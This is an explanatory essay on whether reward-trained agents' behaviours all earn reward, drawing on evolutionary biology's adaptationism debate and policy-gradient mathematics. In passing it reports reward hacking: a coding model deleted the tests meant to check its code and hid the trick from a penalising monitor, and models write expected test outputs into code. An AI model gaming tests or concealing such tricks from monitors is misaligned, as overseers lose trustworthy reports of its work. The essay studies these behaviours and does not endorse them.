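# Does every behaviour of a reward-trained agent serve a purpose? The evidence and the tests for by-products

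## What it means for a learned behaviour to have a purpose

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error to do things like play Go and chess, control robots and write code. The program acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and a training procedure changes the program so that actions that came with high reward become more frequent. Programs trained this way also do many things nobody asked for. A robot may take a strange detour, or a chatbot may name creatures in answers about something else. An observer who knows that reward shaped the program will readily assume that the odd behaviour earned reward too, and look for its benefit. Whether that inference is sound depends partly on what the observer means by "purpose", which has several meanings.

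### How reward changes an agent

The standard description of a reward-trained agent separates the agent, which makes the decisions, from the environment, which is everything else, including the agent's own body if it has one. At each step the agent receives an observation and produces an action, which may depend on everything it has observed and done so far. The environment responds with a new observation, which may be partly random. Reward is a special observation, a single number that measures progress towards a goal, and the agent's task is to make some total of these numbers as large as possible. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) describe the problem this way and then propose that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program for Go and other board games. Its reward was 0 until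 the last move of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. This is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result and not on the steps that led to it.

An agent's policy is the rule that gives its probability of each action in each situation. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Training repeats three steps. The agent makes several complete attempts at the task, called rollouts. The training program computes a reward for each rollout, then adjusts the network in a step called the update. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, an essay on language models, summarises this procedure in what it calls "grossly simplified" terms as sampling some attempts, scoring them, then doing more of what scored high and less of what scored low.

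An outcome reward gives a single score to the whole rollout. In the simplest methods, the update therefore makes every action in a high-scoring rollout somewhat more probable, whether or not it helped, and every action in a low-scoring rollout somewhat less probable. For an irrelevant action, these increases and decreases should roughly cancel over many rollouts, because the action should turn up about as often in low-scoring rollouts as in high-scoring ones. This holds only if the irrelevant action varies independently of the helpful ones.

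Before reinforcement learning, developers train a language model on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and often then on examples of good answers. The model learns to reproduce the habits of the people who wrote the text. During reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, often after a stretch of written reasoning called a chain of thought, and a person or a program scores the result. The base model is the model before reinforcement learning, and it already has many habits.

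### Reward cause, current use and represented aim

The question "What is this behaviour for?" can be about the past, the present or the agent's inner workings. A behaviour's reward cause is a difference in reward during training that made the behaviour more frequent. It is the behaviour's own reward cause only if the behaviour itself produced that difference. A behaviour's current use is what it contributes to reward now, measured by what the agent loses when the behaviour is removed. A represented aim is an outcome that the agent represents and acts to bring about.

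The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) describes similar distinctions in the philosophy of biology. Larry Wright defined a thing's function as the effect that explains why the thing is there, which corresponds to a reward cause. Robert Cummins defined function as what a part contributes to the capacities of the whole system, as a piston contributes to a car's capacity to carry people, which is close to current use. Norbert Wiener and colleagues argued in 1943 that goal-directed behaviour, in animals or machines, was simply control by feedback. A represented aim requires more than feedback, because the agent must represent the outcome internally and its choice of action must depend on that representation. The outcome need not be reward. *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a simple mathematical model, distinguishes reasoning that seeks reward from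 behaviour that achieves high reward without the agent thinking about reward.

Each of the three can occur alone, as an invented example shows. A robot carries parcels in a simulated warehouse. Its engineers first train the network to imitate recordings of human drivers, then switch to reinforcement learning. At the end of each shift, the robot receives one point for every parcel in the right bay. The finished robot delivers all ten parcels with time to spare.

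The robot swings wide at one corner. Early in training, a pallet stuck out there, and rollouts in which the robot cut the corner ended in a crash and a low score. The engineers later removed the pallet. The wide turn has a reward cause, but it has no current use, because the robot still delivers ten parcels if someone forces it to turn tightly. The network also doesn't represent any outcome that the turn would bring about, and the view of the corner alone triggers the turn.

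The robot also pauses at every crossing, as the human drivers did. There was no other traffic in training, so pausing never affected reward. After training, the engineers put a second robot on the floor, and now a robot that fails to pause will collide and lose parcels. The pause has a current use, but reward did not cause it and the network does not represent a goal for it.

When the tenth parcel is in place, the robot drives to the charging dock. Suppose the engineers find that its network estimates the distance to the dock, that the robot makes whichever move the estimate favours, and that it takes another aisle if they block one. Being at the dock is then a represented aim. But the robot has never earned a point for being there, and after the tenth parcel nothing it does can change its score for the shift. The behaviour comes from the human drivers, who parked there.

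The three often coincide, as when the robot steers towards the bay on a parcel's label, which is probably why people use one word for all of them. But each requires different evidence. A reward cause lies in the agent's training history, so an investigator needs a record of that training or a new training run with a changed reward. Testing for current use requires an ablation, in which an experimenter removes or disables a behaviour or component to see what changes. To establish a represented aim, an investigator has to vary the circumstances, look inside the network, or both.

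### Selection of and selection for

The problem with reward causes is that a behaviour can become more frequent under reward without having earned any. Biologists face the same problem with natural selection, and the philosopher Elliott Sober's 1984 book *The Nature of Selection* supplied terms for it, using a child's toy as an illustration. *From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) describes the toy as a stack of platforms with holes that get narrower at each level down. When balls of different sizes are put in at the top and the toy is shaken, only the smallest reach the bottom, and these happen to be green. (They are black in Sober's own passage, which the blog Hodges' Model (2017) reprints.) In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* green balls, because they are the ones that ended up at the bottom, but selection *for* small size, because colour had no effect on which balls got through.

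Sober (2010) gives a causal definition of "selection for" in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*. There is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms in that population to reproduce more successfully. Selection of a trait requires only that the organisms with the trait have higher fitness on average, as Sober (2008) explains in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*. The distinction extends fairly easily to learning. Some philosophers of mind already define a thing's function as what natural selection "or some other similar process" selected it for, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. In reinforcement learning, there is selection for a behaviour when the behaviour itself raises reward, and selection of a behaviour when the rollouts that contain it score better on average, for whatever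 reason.

The difference can be large enough to make a harmful behaviour spread. Suppose the warehouse has a narrow passage that shortens the route, so that the robot delivers ten parcels in a shift if it uses the passage and six if it goes the long way round. The human drivers sounded their horns in the passage, and at the start of training the robot does the same. The engineers dislike the noise and deduct one point from any shift in which the horn sounds. Shifts with the passage and the horn now score 9, and silent shifts by the long way score 6. As long as every rollout is one of these two types, the updates make the horn more frequent despite the penalty. If the horn and the passage had varied independently, with the robot using the passage in half its shifts, the average score would have been 7 with the horn (9 and 5) and 8 without it (10 and 6), and the horn would have died out.

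Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini attacked the distinction in their book *What Darwin Got Wrong*. Every animal whose heart pumps blood also has a heart that makes a thumping noise. They argued that natural selection has no mind to tell the two apart, so there can be no fact about which of them there was selection for. Sober replied that selection for a trait is a causal matter, and that experimenters separate causes from accompaniments all the time. One could stop a heart from pumping while it goes on thumping, or muffle it while it pumps, and see which animals survive. Geneticists do something similar when they knock out one of two genes that always occur together. The reply seems right, and it applies to trained agents too, because an update is as mindless as natural selection. If the horn and the passage always occur together, the update strengthens both, and even a complete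 record of the training run may not show which of them mattered, but an engineer can find out quickly by disconnecting the horn.

The toy is a filter, but Luque objects that selection can work without removing anything. He offers a game in which each blue ball makes two copies of itself in every generation and each red ball makes one. No ball disappears, but by the sixth generation there are 243 blue balls and 32 red ones. Reinforcement learning is more like the game than the toy, since an update shifts probability towards some actions and seldom rules the others out. But unlike the balls, which are separate objects, a neural network's policy is a single set of values that governs behaviour in every situation, so a change that comes from reward in one situation can alter what the agent does in another.

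### Five origins of a behaviour without a purpose of its own

A by-product is a behaviour or internal structure that became frequent for some reason other than its own effect on reward. Biologists often call this a "spandrel". Behaviours that are carried along, inherited or due to drift are by-products in this strict sense. Vestigial and transferred behaviours look much the same to someone watching the finished agent, but reward did cause them at some point in their history.

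| Origin | How the behaviour came about | Example from the warehouse | Reward cause of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried along | It occurred together with something else that raised reward | Sounding the horn in the narrow passage | None |
| Inherited from the base model | It was there before reinforcement learning began, and training left it in place | Driving to the dock after the last parcel | None |
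| Drift | Its frequency changed through chance in sampling, with no difference in reward | Passing a pillar on the left, when the right is just as quick | None |
| Vestigial | It once raised reward and persists after it has stopped doing so | Swinging wide where the pallet used to be | Yes, at an earlier time |
| Transfer | It appears where it never earned reward, after earning reward elsewhere | Slowing down on dry, shiny floors, after training in which slowing on wet floors saved parcels | Yes, in other situations |

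The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* defines drift in evolutionary biology as random change in a trait that comes from the finite size of a population. Training can drift too, because each batch contains a finite number of rollouts. In one batch, the robot's better shifts may by chance include more passes to the left of the pillar. The update then makes the robot more likely to pass on the left, and the next batch starts from there. Neither side earns more reward than the other, so nothing pushes the robot back.

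Language models' chains of thought provide less artificial examples. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* discusses a model that learned to approve or reject loan applications under a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. Early in training, some answers fit the rule by luck, and the update strengthens those answers together with whatever reasoning came before them, even if the reasoning never mentions Canada. The essay calls this reasoning "vestigial", but a vestigial organ once had a function, and this reasoning may never have had one. The essay also describes a better example of a vestige, in a model that OpenAI trained on programming problems. The model could get its reward by deleting the tests meant to check its code, and a monitor penalised any open mention of the trick. The model learned to write a long attempt at an honest solution and then tamper with the tests anyway. The essay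 speculates that these long attempts had once helped the model solve problems and persisted after they stopped mattering.

One behaviour can have more than one of these origins. The robot got its horn habit from the drivers, and the passage later extended it. A behaviour's origin also doesn't determine its current use. The pause at the crossings came from the base model and now prevents collisions.

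### Why the answer matters

If some of a trained agent's behaviours are by-products, with no reward cause of their own, its rewards alone are not enough to predict what it will do. Someone who read the warehouse robot's scoring rule would find a penalty for using the horn and would expect a quiet robot. To foresee the noise, they would have to know how the human drivers behaved and which rollouts the robot happened to try. If every behaviour had its own reward cause, an engineer could work out what the agent would do from the scoring rule and the situations in which it had trained, and would respond to any surprise by looking for an overlooked reward. Some biologists hold a comparable view of evolution. Empirical adaptationism, as defined by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith and quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes the claim that one can largely predict and explain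 the outcome of evolution by attending to selection alone.

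## The case for explaining abilities by reward, and the case against

Silver and colleagues come closest to making such a claim about artificial agents. Their hypothesis, as quoted in *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), is that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" by an agent in an environment. Researchers more often set a separate problem for each ability. McGill University course slides on the hypothesis give object recognition as the usual problem for perception, and predicting the next word as one for language. According to the slides, this approach has brought great progress within each specialism but great difficulty in combining the results. Silver and colleagues propose that pursuing a single reward could produce all the abilities at once.

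Silver and colleagues' examples include a squirrel, a kitchen robot and AlphaZero. The squirrel's reward might be survival time, reproductive success or the avoidance of pain. The robot's might be the cleanliness of the kitchen, and *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) reproduces their passage on what this would require. The robot needs perception to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, memory to find utensils again, language to predict future mess from what people say, and social intelligence to encourage young children to make less mess. Silver and colleagues conclude that a behaviour that maximises cleanliness must yield all these abilities. AlphaZero is an existing system that learned to play several games better than any human.

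The hypothesis is attractive mainly because it explains why an ability exists. A network trained on labelled photographs of cups recognises cups because an engineer chose that task, and nothing in the training shows what recognising cups is good for. The kitchen robot recognises dirty cups because a robot that couldn't would leave them on the table and get less reward. Reward also explains why the robot's abilities fit together, since remembering where the cups are is useful only if the robot can also see and lift them.

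By this argument, an agent with a high score must have any ability that the score requires. It doesn't follow that everything the agent does was necessary for the score, or even helped. The robot has to see the cups to clean them, but it may also tap each one twice before picking it up. The word "subserving" suggests that abilities exist for the sake of reward, but Silver and colleagues apply it to a short list: knowledge and learning, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation, imitation and general intelligence. Someone can accept the hypothesis for everything on that list and still think that the tapping is a by-product.

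Even the step from reward to ability depends on more than reward. Glukhov, a researcher at the bank JPMorgan Chase, rejects the kitchen passage's claim that a robot must have social intelligence to maximise cleanliness. The robot could also do so by destroying everything that makes a mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. Maximising cleanliness requires social intelligence only if the robot's designers have ruled out the easier methods in advance.

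*Building artificial intelligence* (TechTalks, 2021), an essay by Roitblat, points out that AlphaZero's developers gave it the rules, a procedure for searching through sequences of moves, and a network that turns a board position into a probability for each move. They nonetheless described it as learning from a blank slate. AlphaZero could never have learned to pile up the stones or throw the board on the floor, because it had no way of doing either. The essay also mentions the psychologist B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which received grain for pecking a lit disc. Researchers found years later that pigeons peck a lit disc in a dark box even without grain. Reward may have made the pecking more frequent, but the pigeons already had the habit, much as the warehouse robot already had its pause at the crossings from the human drivers.

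Vamplew and colleagues object for a different reason. An animal has to balance pain, which needs an immediate response, against hunger, which can wait for hours or days, and they argue that no single reward signal could combine the two. They still agree that a single reward is enough for learning, imitation and the development of language, though not for language in its full human complexity. Their dispute with Silver and colleagues makes little difference to by-products, because if a habit affects none of an agent's rewards, several rewards explain it no better than one.

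### Spandrels and untested stories

Biologists had a similar argument about natural selection some forty years earlier. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, attacked what they called the adaptationist programme, the practice of breaking an organism into separate traits and explaining each as optimally shaped by selection for some function. They begin with St Mark's in Venice, whose great dome rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Anyone who puts a dome on rounded arches gets spandrels, whether or not they want somewhere to put mosaics. In St Mark's, each of the four spandrels contains a mosaic, with an evangelist in the wide upper part and a man pouring water from a pitcher in the narrow part below. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor might wrongly think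 the architect planned the building around them.

The spandrels have a current use, but that use doesn't explain why they are there. The same may be true of the tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus*. A Boston museum suggested on a label that they helped the animal get up from lying down. Perhaps they did, but Gould and Lewontin trace them to the longer front legs of related dinosaurs, and the shortening may simply have come with the evolution of a larger head and hind legs.

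They also complain that biologists accept stories about function because the stories are plausible. In one study, a biologist named Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident males were away. He did this three times at ten-day intervals, once before the females laid their eggs and twice afterwards. The first time, the returning males were very aggressive towards the dummy and fairly aggressive towards their mates. Later, they were less aggressive towards the dummy and almost never aggressive towards their mates. Barash concluded that males respond most strongly to a rival while the rival could still father the chicks. But the males may just have recognised the dummy. Barash could have tested this by showing it to some males for the first time after the eggs were laid, but he didn't.

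When another team repeated the experiment with a closely related species, the males never attacked their mates. The team suggested that this species might have fewer replacement mates, so a male that drove his mate away would struggle to find another. With that explanation, both results agreed with evolutionary theory, and the team presumed that any careful study would. Gould and Lewontin ask, "what good is a theory that cannot fail in careful study".

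When one explanation of a trained agent's behaviour by reward fails, people can simply replace it with another. Suppose a chatbot opens its answers with a compliment, and someone proposes that human raters reward compliments. An experiment then shows that raters give the same scores without them. The next proposal is that compliments keep the conversation going, but the length of the conversation turns out not to affect the reward. The third is that compliments give the model time to plan its answer. That could be true, but so far the only support for it is that the other two explanations failed.

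Gould and Lewontin agreed that selection was the most important cause of evolutionary change, but they wanted biologists to consider other causes too. Several of the causes they list resemble the origins of by-products in trained agents. Drift can spread a trait that makes no difference or even does some harm. Selection on one trait can also change another. For example, selecting mice for body size alone also changes their brain size. A problem may also have several equally good solutions. On windy, rocky coasts in the West Indies, the land snail *Cerion* almost always develops a white, thick, squat shell, for ordinary adaptive reasons. But there are at least two ways for the shell to become white, two to become thick and three to become squat, and snails in the Bahamas show all twelve combinations. Selection explains why the shells are white, but it may not explain why they become white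 in different ways in different places. Similarly, reward may not explain why two training runs end with the same score but different habits.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a good reply from adaptationists. Their main tool is the optimality model, which predicts what a trait would be like if selection were the only important influence on it, given certain background constraints. When the real trait differs from the prediction, biologists may discover a constraint they had missed, which they can use to build a better model. Assuming optimality may therefore be the best way to find traits that selection has not optimised.

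An engineer can use the same method on the warehouse robot. In the best possible shift, the robot goes through the narrow passage in silence and scores 10. The trained robot sounds its horn in the passage and scores 9. The engineer can infer from the missing point that something other than the horn's own effect on reward is keeping it in use. But this only works for by-products that lower the score. The robot also passes a pillar on the left, although the right is just as quick. That habit is consistent with the optimality model, but the model doesn't explain it. Someone who checks only whether a behaviour is compatible with the highest score will count every harmless habit as evidence that reward explains behaviour.

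### Three kinds of adaptationism

People who argue about adaptationism are often arguing about different claims. Godfrey-Smith, whose definitions the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, distinguishes empirical, explanatory and methodological adaptationism. The three are logically independent, and each has a counterpart claim about trained agents.

Empirical adaptationism is the claim that selection alone largely predicts and explains how evolution turns out. The corresponding claim about agents is that reward and the training situations alone largely predict and explain how a trained agent turns out. This would be false if many of the agent's behaviours were by-products. Orzack and Sober have proposed a way to test the biological claim one trait at a time, and researchers could similarly test an agent's behaviours one at a time.

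Explanatory adaptationism holds that the big question in biology is why organisms seem so well designed, and that selection has special importance because it answers that question. For agents, the big question would be why they are so competent, and reward would matter most because it explains that competence. A person can hold this view and still believe that most of an agent's small habits are by-products, since they are not trying to explain those habits. The hypothesis of Silver and colleagues is easiest to defend in this form.

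Methodological adaptationism is the advice to look for good design first, because that is the most efficient way to find the true explanation, even if it turns out to be something else. For an agent, this means first asking what reward the behaviour might have earned. This is often sensible, because engineers usually have the scoring rule and can easily check it for a loophole. But the search may never end. The bluebird researchers always had another explanation available, and an engineer who has ruled out three benefits can think of a fourth. To follow the advice safely, an investigator needs to decide beforehand which results would count against there being any benefit.

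Many biologists accept the explanatory and methodological kinds of adaptationism but reject the empirical kind. The same position seems reasonable for trained agents. Whether all their behaviours serve a purpose is an empirical question, and we can't settle it by pointing to the impressive abilities that reward produces.

### Whether an explanation by reward can fail

Some critics of Silver and colleagues argue that no behaviour could count against an explanation by reward. The TechTalks essay argues that their reasoning is circular because they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence as the result of maximising reward. It compares them to a character in a Molière play who says opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing property. This criticism seems fair to the hypothesis in its most general form, but less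 fair to the examples. Nobody defines eyesight as the ability to get reward, so if a robot that earns points only for clean kitchens learns to see, that is a real discovery about what reward can do.

The essay also compares Silver and colleagues to Skinner, whose account of language Noam Chomsky attacked in 1959. Suppose someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch". On Skinner's account, the person must have been rewarded before for saying "Dutch" in the presence of some feature of the painting. If the person had said "hideous" or "let's get some lunch" instead, Skinner would have had to assume another feature and another reward. He had no independent evidence for any of these features or rewards.

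Glukhov shows how an explanation can get into this position. A typical innovator can expect very little reward, perhaps even a small loss, while the rest of society gets most of the benefit. One can still explain innovation by reward if a sense of calling and personal fulfilment count as rewards too. But if the reward has to include everything in the innovator's life that might matter, he argues, it becomes impossible to say what the innovator is maximising. Glukhov thinks the explanation fails if reward means income, and it becomes impossible to refute only if its defenders are free to change what counts as reward.

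A little mathematics shows how much freedom that gives them. Suppose an observer has seen everything an agent does, and asks which rewards would make this behaviour the best possible. Let V(π, R) be the average total reward that a policy π collects under a reward R. The policy is optimal for R if

V(π, R) ≥ V(π′, R) for every other policy π′.

If R is zero for everything, both sides are zero and every policy is optimal, including one that makes a robot drive in circles. Other rewards favour the observed behaviour over all others. If the agent always takes the same action in the same situation, and the task lasts a fixed number of steps, we can construct such a reward for any behaviour, even a foolish one, by awarding a point for each action the agent would take and nothing for any other.

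More natural rewards are hard to tell apart too. One point per parcel and ten points per parcel make the same behaviour optimal in the warehouse. The engineers could also add a point whenever the robot enters the third aisle and subtract one whenever it leaves. If every shift starts and ends outside that aisle, these points cancel, and the best behaviour stays the same. So even someone who has watched an agent in every situation and knows that its behaviour is optimal can't work out its reward from the behaviour alone, let alone conclude that each part of the behaviour earned something.

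This is a serious problem for explaining the behaviour of squirrels and entrepreneurs, because nobody can look up their rewards. Anyone explaining a squirrel's behaviour can choose survival, offspring or comfort as the reward. The engineers of an artificial agent, however, chose its reward before the behaviour appeared, and they have the program that computes it. A reward that is always zero also fits the finished behaviour, but the engineers know they didn't use it, and in the simplest training methods it would have left the network unchanged.

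A specific claim about the training reward can therefore be proved wrong. If someone claims that the warehouse robot earned points for sounding its horn, the scoring rule shows that this is false. They may then claim that the horn helped the robot deliver enough extra parcels to outweigh the penalty. This is harder to check, but it predicts that a robot with a disconnected horn will deliver fewer parcels, and in the example it delivers just as many. Gould and Lewontin tell a similar story about fingerprints. The philosopher Herbert Spencer proposed that the ridges on the fingers protect the delicate mouths of the sweat glands. For this to be true, the glands would have to open in the valleys between the ridges. Francis Galton, who studied fingerprints, replied that the argument was beautiful but that the glands open along the crests.

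With language models, the reward often comes from a second neural network that has learned to imitate human judgements. Engineers can compute this reward for any answer, but they can't easily tell which features of the answer raise it. They can still test whether a particular feature does, for example by scoring pairs of answers that differ only in whether they open with a compliment. Explanations by reward therefore don't have to be as vague as "it must have earned reward somehow", which critics rightly say explains nothing.

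### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

An explanation by reward can be right about what caused a behaviour but misleading about what the agent is trying to do. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward shapes an agent's network without necessarily becoming the agent's aim. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He expects that most trained agents will not be reward optimizers.

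In one of Turner's examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led to the rubbish going in, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason why it would, because training has strengthened its pursuit of rubbish and not thoughts about the button. Reward caused the robot's behaviour, but its aim, if it represents one, is to get rubbish into the bin.

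Turner argues that training can select for agents that get high reward without producing agents that want reward. Evolution selected for the spread of an organism's genes, but it didn't produce organisms whose main aim is to spread their genes. Vamplew and colleagues similarly describe animals as having drives, such as hunger, thirst and social contact, that tend to lead to reproduction without the animals needing to represent reproduction as a goal. Turner adds that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a certain place, and that place contains the only red object, then training favours agents that seek reward, the place or red objects. The score can't distinguish these aims, just as it can't distinguish the horn from the passage when the two always occur together.

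Another objection comes from mathematical proofs that some learning methods end up with the best possible policy for their reward. If pressing the button gave more reward than anything else, such a method would eventually lead the robot to press it. But these proofs depend on conditions that real agents don't meet, such as trying every action at least once. Turner points out that a real robot that did this would soon destroy itself.

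Humans are a harder case for Turner. The brain has its own reward signals, and people seem to care about pleasure. Turner accepts that some people value it strongly and many value it a little. He guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. His conclusion therefore depends partly on what an agent's reward is compared to. If it is like evolutionary success, the evidence from living things suggests that the agent will ignore it, but if it is like the reward signal in a brain, the evidence suggests that the agent will care about it at least somewhat.

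The essay also somewhat oversimplifies training. In Turner's story about a person eating pizza, the brain identifies the thoughts that were responsible for the reward and strengthens them. The simplest updates for artificial agents can't identify the responsible thoughts. Turner corrected part of this account in November 2022, when he withdrew the claim that reward generally reinforces the computations that came before it and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The correction matters because a training method that always found the responsible thoughts would leave little room for by-products.

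In a review published with the essay, a reader agrees that reward is not by definition an agent's aim, but has some sympathy with critics who think it is a reasonable hypothesis that agents aim at reward and that Turner goes a bit too far. Language models have strengthened the critics' case because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. A model may therefore already reason about what would score well, and updates can then strengthen that reasoning. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this possibility. He has since accepted the point and now considers reward-seeking agents more likely than he did then.

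In reward hacking, an agent gets a high score in a way that its developers didn't intend. Language models often do this, for example by writing the expected outputs of a test into their code instead of solving the problem. Turner later argued that these cases don't refute his essay, because "reward hacking" covers two different things. An agent can find an unintended way to pass the tests, or it can try to raise the reward number for its own sake, perhaps by overwriting the program that computes it. He says that almost everything observed so far is of the first type, and that his essay was about the second.

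The distinction is a good one, because a model that copies in the answers may be aiming only to pass the tests. But the same action could also come from a wish for reward, so examples of reward hacking can't settle the dispute for either side. Even when a chain of thought mentions reward, the word may loosely mean doing well. Whoever is right, the dispute is about represented aims, and settling it wouldn't show whether reward produced all of an agent's behaviours. Reward can produce every behaviour of an agent that doesn't care about it, and an agent that cares only about reward can still have habits that never earned any.

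### How far the comparison with evolution goes

Both sides of these debates borrow from biology, and the comparison holds in several respects. Natural selection and reinforcement learning both work on whatever variation is available, and both allow drift and traits that are carried along with others. Both can also produce a general rule that goes wrong in a particular case. Glukhov describes a bee struggling against a window pane. The bee's tendency to fly towards light usually takes it away from dark places it has already explored. Selection did not favour flying into glass, and some bees die before they find a way out.

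Perhaps the most useful difference is in the evidence. Biologists have poor access to evolutionary history, and several accounts of it often fit the same facts. Engineers can record every rollout and its score, save copies of the network as it changes, and repeat the training with a different reward. They could even answer a question like the one about the snails by repeating a training run twenty times from different random starting points. If a habit appeared in every run, chance alone would be an unlikely explanation. If it appeared in only six, history probably played a part, though the habit might also be rewarding but hard to discover. This advantage over biology is greatest for small agents, because repeating the training of a large language model is very expensive and people outside the company that made it rarely have the records.

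Related species often share a trait because they inherited it from a common ancestor, so biologists don't count ten such species as ten independent pieces of evidence that selection favoured it. Engineers have to make the same correction. If ten chatbots built from one base model share a verbal habit, they may have inherited it from that model. Ten chatbots with the same habit but unrelated base models would be better evidence that reward produced it, though they might still have learned it from similar text.

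Evolution also differs from training in that it acts on a population, while an ordinary training run changes a single network. Animals with a harmful trait can die out while others without it survive. If a useful behaviour and a useless one depend on the same values in the network, training can't separate them by keeping one network and discarding another. Genes can also affect several traits at once, but adaptationists expect new mutations to break such links given enough time. Developers may stop a training run before it breaks the links between a network's behaviours.

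Training is also more efficient than evolution at retaining helpful changes. Most new mutations, even helpful ones, disappear by chance. Gould and Lewontin give the probability that a helpful mutation will spread as only 2s, where s is the strength of selection for it, so a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage has about a 2 per cent chance. The simplest training methods make a helpful action more probable as soon as it occurs in a high-scoring rollout, but they do the same for any useless actions in that rollout.

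## What reward-driven updates guarantee about a behaviour

An action that doesn't affect reward may be reinforced after a lucky rollout, but it should be weakened about as much after an unlucky one. Under the policy gradient, the formula behind many reward-driven training methods, these updates cancel exactly on average for a simple policy. In real training, a neutral behaviour can still spread or persist for any of three reasons: the run has a finite number of rollouts, the network uses the same parameters in many situations, and training usually starts from a model that already has habits.

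### The push on a single action

Suppose the warehouse robot has a separate adjustable value θ(s, a) for every action a in every situation s, and nothing else to adjust. A rule called softmax turns these values into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(θ(s, a)) / Σ exp(θ(s, b)), with the sum over all actions b.

Raising one action's value makes that action more probable and all its alternatives less probable.

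With only one decision to make, we can leave out s. Let Q(a) be the average reward that follows action a, and let V be the robot's overall average, which is the sum of π(a) × Q(a) over all actions. If θ(a) rises slightly, π(a) grows at the rate π(a) × (1 − π(a)), and the probability of each alternative b shrinks at the rate π(a) × π(b). Multiplying each change by the reward that follows, and adding them all up, gives the rate at which V changes:

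π(a) × (Q(a) − V).

The action's advantage, A(a) = Q(a) − V, measures how a single action compares with the current policy (*On the Linear Convergence of Policy Gradient under Hadamard Parameterization*, 2023).

For example, the robot delivers ten parcels in a shift if it takes the narrow passage and six if it goes the long way round. If it takes the passage in a quarter of its shifts, it averages seven parcels per shift. The passage has an advantage of 3 and gets a push of 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. The long way has an advantage of −1 and gets a push of 0.75 × −1 = −0.75. At the pillar, both sides lead to the same average score, so both have an advantage of zero and get no push.

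With many situations, the push also depends on how often the robot reaches each one. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the full formula for a softmax policy:

push on θ(s, a) = d(s) × π(a | s) × A(s, a) / (1 − γ).

Here d(s) is the share of time the robot spends in situation s, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because the factor 1 / (1 − γ) is the same for every action, the push is proportional to visits × probability × advantage, and it is zero if any of the three is zero.

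### Why advantage measures a causal effect

Advantage is a difference between averages, which can mislead people about causes. Patients who take a medicine may die at a higher rate than those who don't because they were sicker to begin with. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the medicine at random.

Each step of a policy is something like a randomised trial. The robot picks its action at random, with probabilities that depend only on what it has observed. So before the choice, the shifts in which it passes the pillar on the left do not differ systematically from those in which it passes on the right. Any difference in average reward afterwards must be an effect of the choice. This causal reading follows from how the agent chooses and is not part of the policy gradient theorem.

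The effect is an average and depends on what the agent does next. Picking up a parcel has a large advantage if the robot then delivers it and none if the robot always drops it at the next corner. An action that gains a parcel in half of all shifts and loses one in the other half also has zero advantage.

The comparison must also start from a single situation, as the robot's horn shows. Over whole shifts, sounding the horn correlates with high scores because the robot sounds it only in the passage. But suppose the robot is already in the passage and sounds the horn with probability 0.9. It scores 9 with the horn and 10 without, so its average score is 9.1. The horn therefore has an advantage of −0.1 and gets a push of −0.09, while silence gets a push of +0.09.

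The horn may nonetheless sound more often overall. At the entrance, the passage is worth 9.1 points and the long way only 6, so the robot learns to use the passage more often. If it used to enter the passage in a quarter of its shifts, the horn sounded in 22.5 per cent of all shifts. Once it always enters, the horn sounds in 60 per cent of shifts, even if the probability of sounding it within the passage has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6. The formula describes how the agent acts once it is in a situation, but the overall frequency of a behaviour also depends on how often the agent reaches that situation.

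### Drift in a finite number of rollouts

The true advantages are unknown during training, so the algorithm estimates the gradient of expected reward from rollouts. REINFORCE, the simplest method, multiplies the reward by the rate at which the log-probability of the chosen action changes with each parameter. The estimate is right on average, but a particular run may move some way in a direction that doesn't increase expected reward.

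Let A be passing the pillar on the left and B passing it on the right. The agent chooses A with probability p = sigmoid(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)), where θ is a single adjustable value. Either choice earns a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, choosing A raises θ by 1 − p and choosing B lowers it by p.

The robot starts at θ = 0, where p is 0.50. It happens to choose A, so θ rises to 0.50 and p to 0.62. If it chooses A again, θ rises by another 0.38 and p reaches 0.71. The robot now has a clear preference for the left, although the expected change in θ was zero both times. At p = 0.62, for example, a 62 per cent chance of rising by 0.38 exactly balances a 38 per cent chance of falling by 0.62. The robot has a 62 per cent chance of choosing the same side in its first two shifts, so it is likely to develop a preference this strong for one side or the other.

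The size of the reward matters too, even though both sides earn the same amount. If each side earned 10 points, the first choice alone would take p from 0.50 to above 0.99.

The usual remedy is a baseline, a number that the program subtracts from every reward before the update. If the baseline exactly equals the expected reward, which is 1 here, both choices count as 1 − 1 = 0 and θ never changes. Subtracting a baseline doesn't alter the expected update, because the baseline multiplies changes that average zero.

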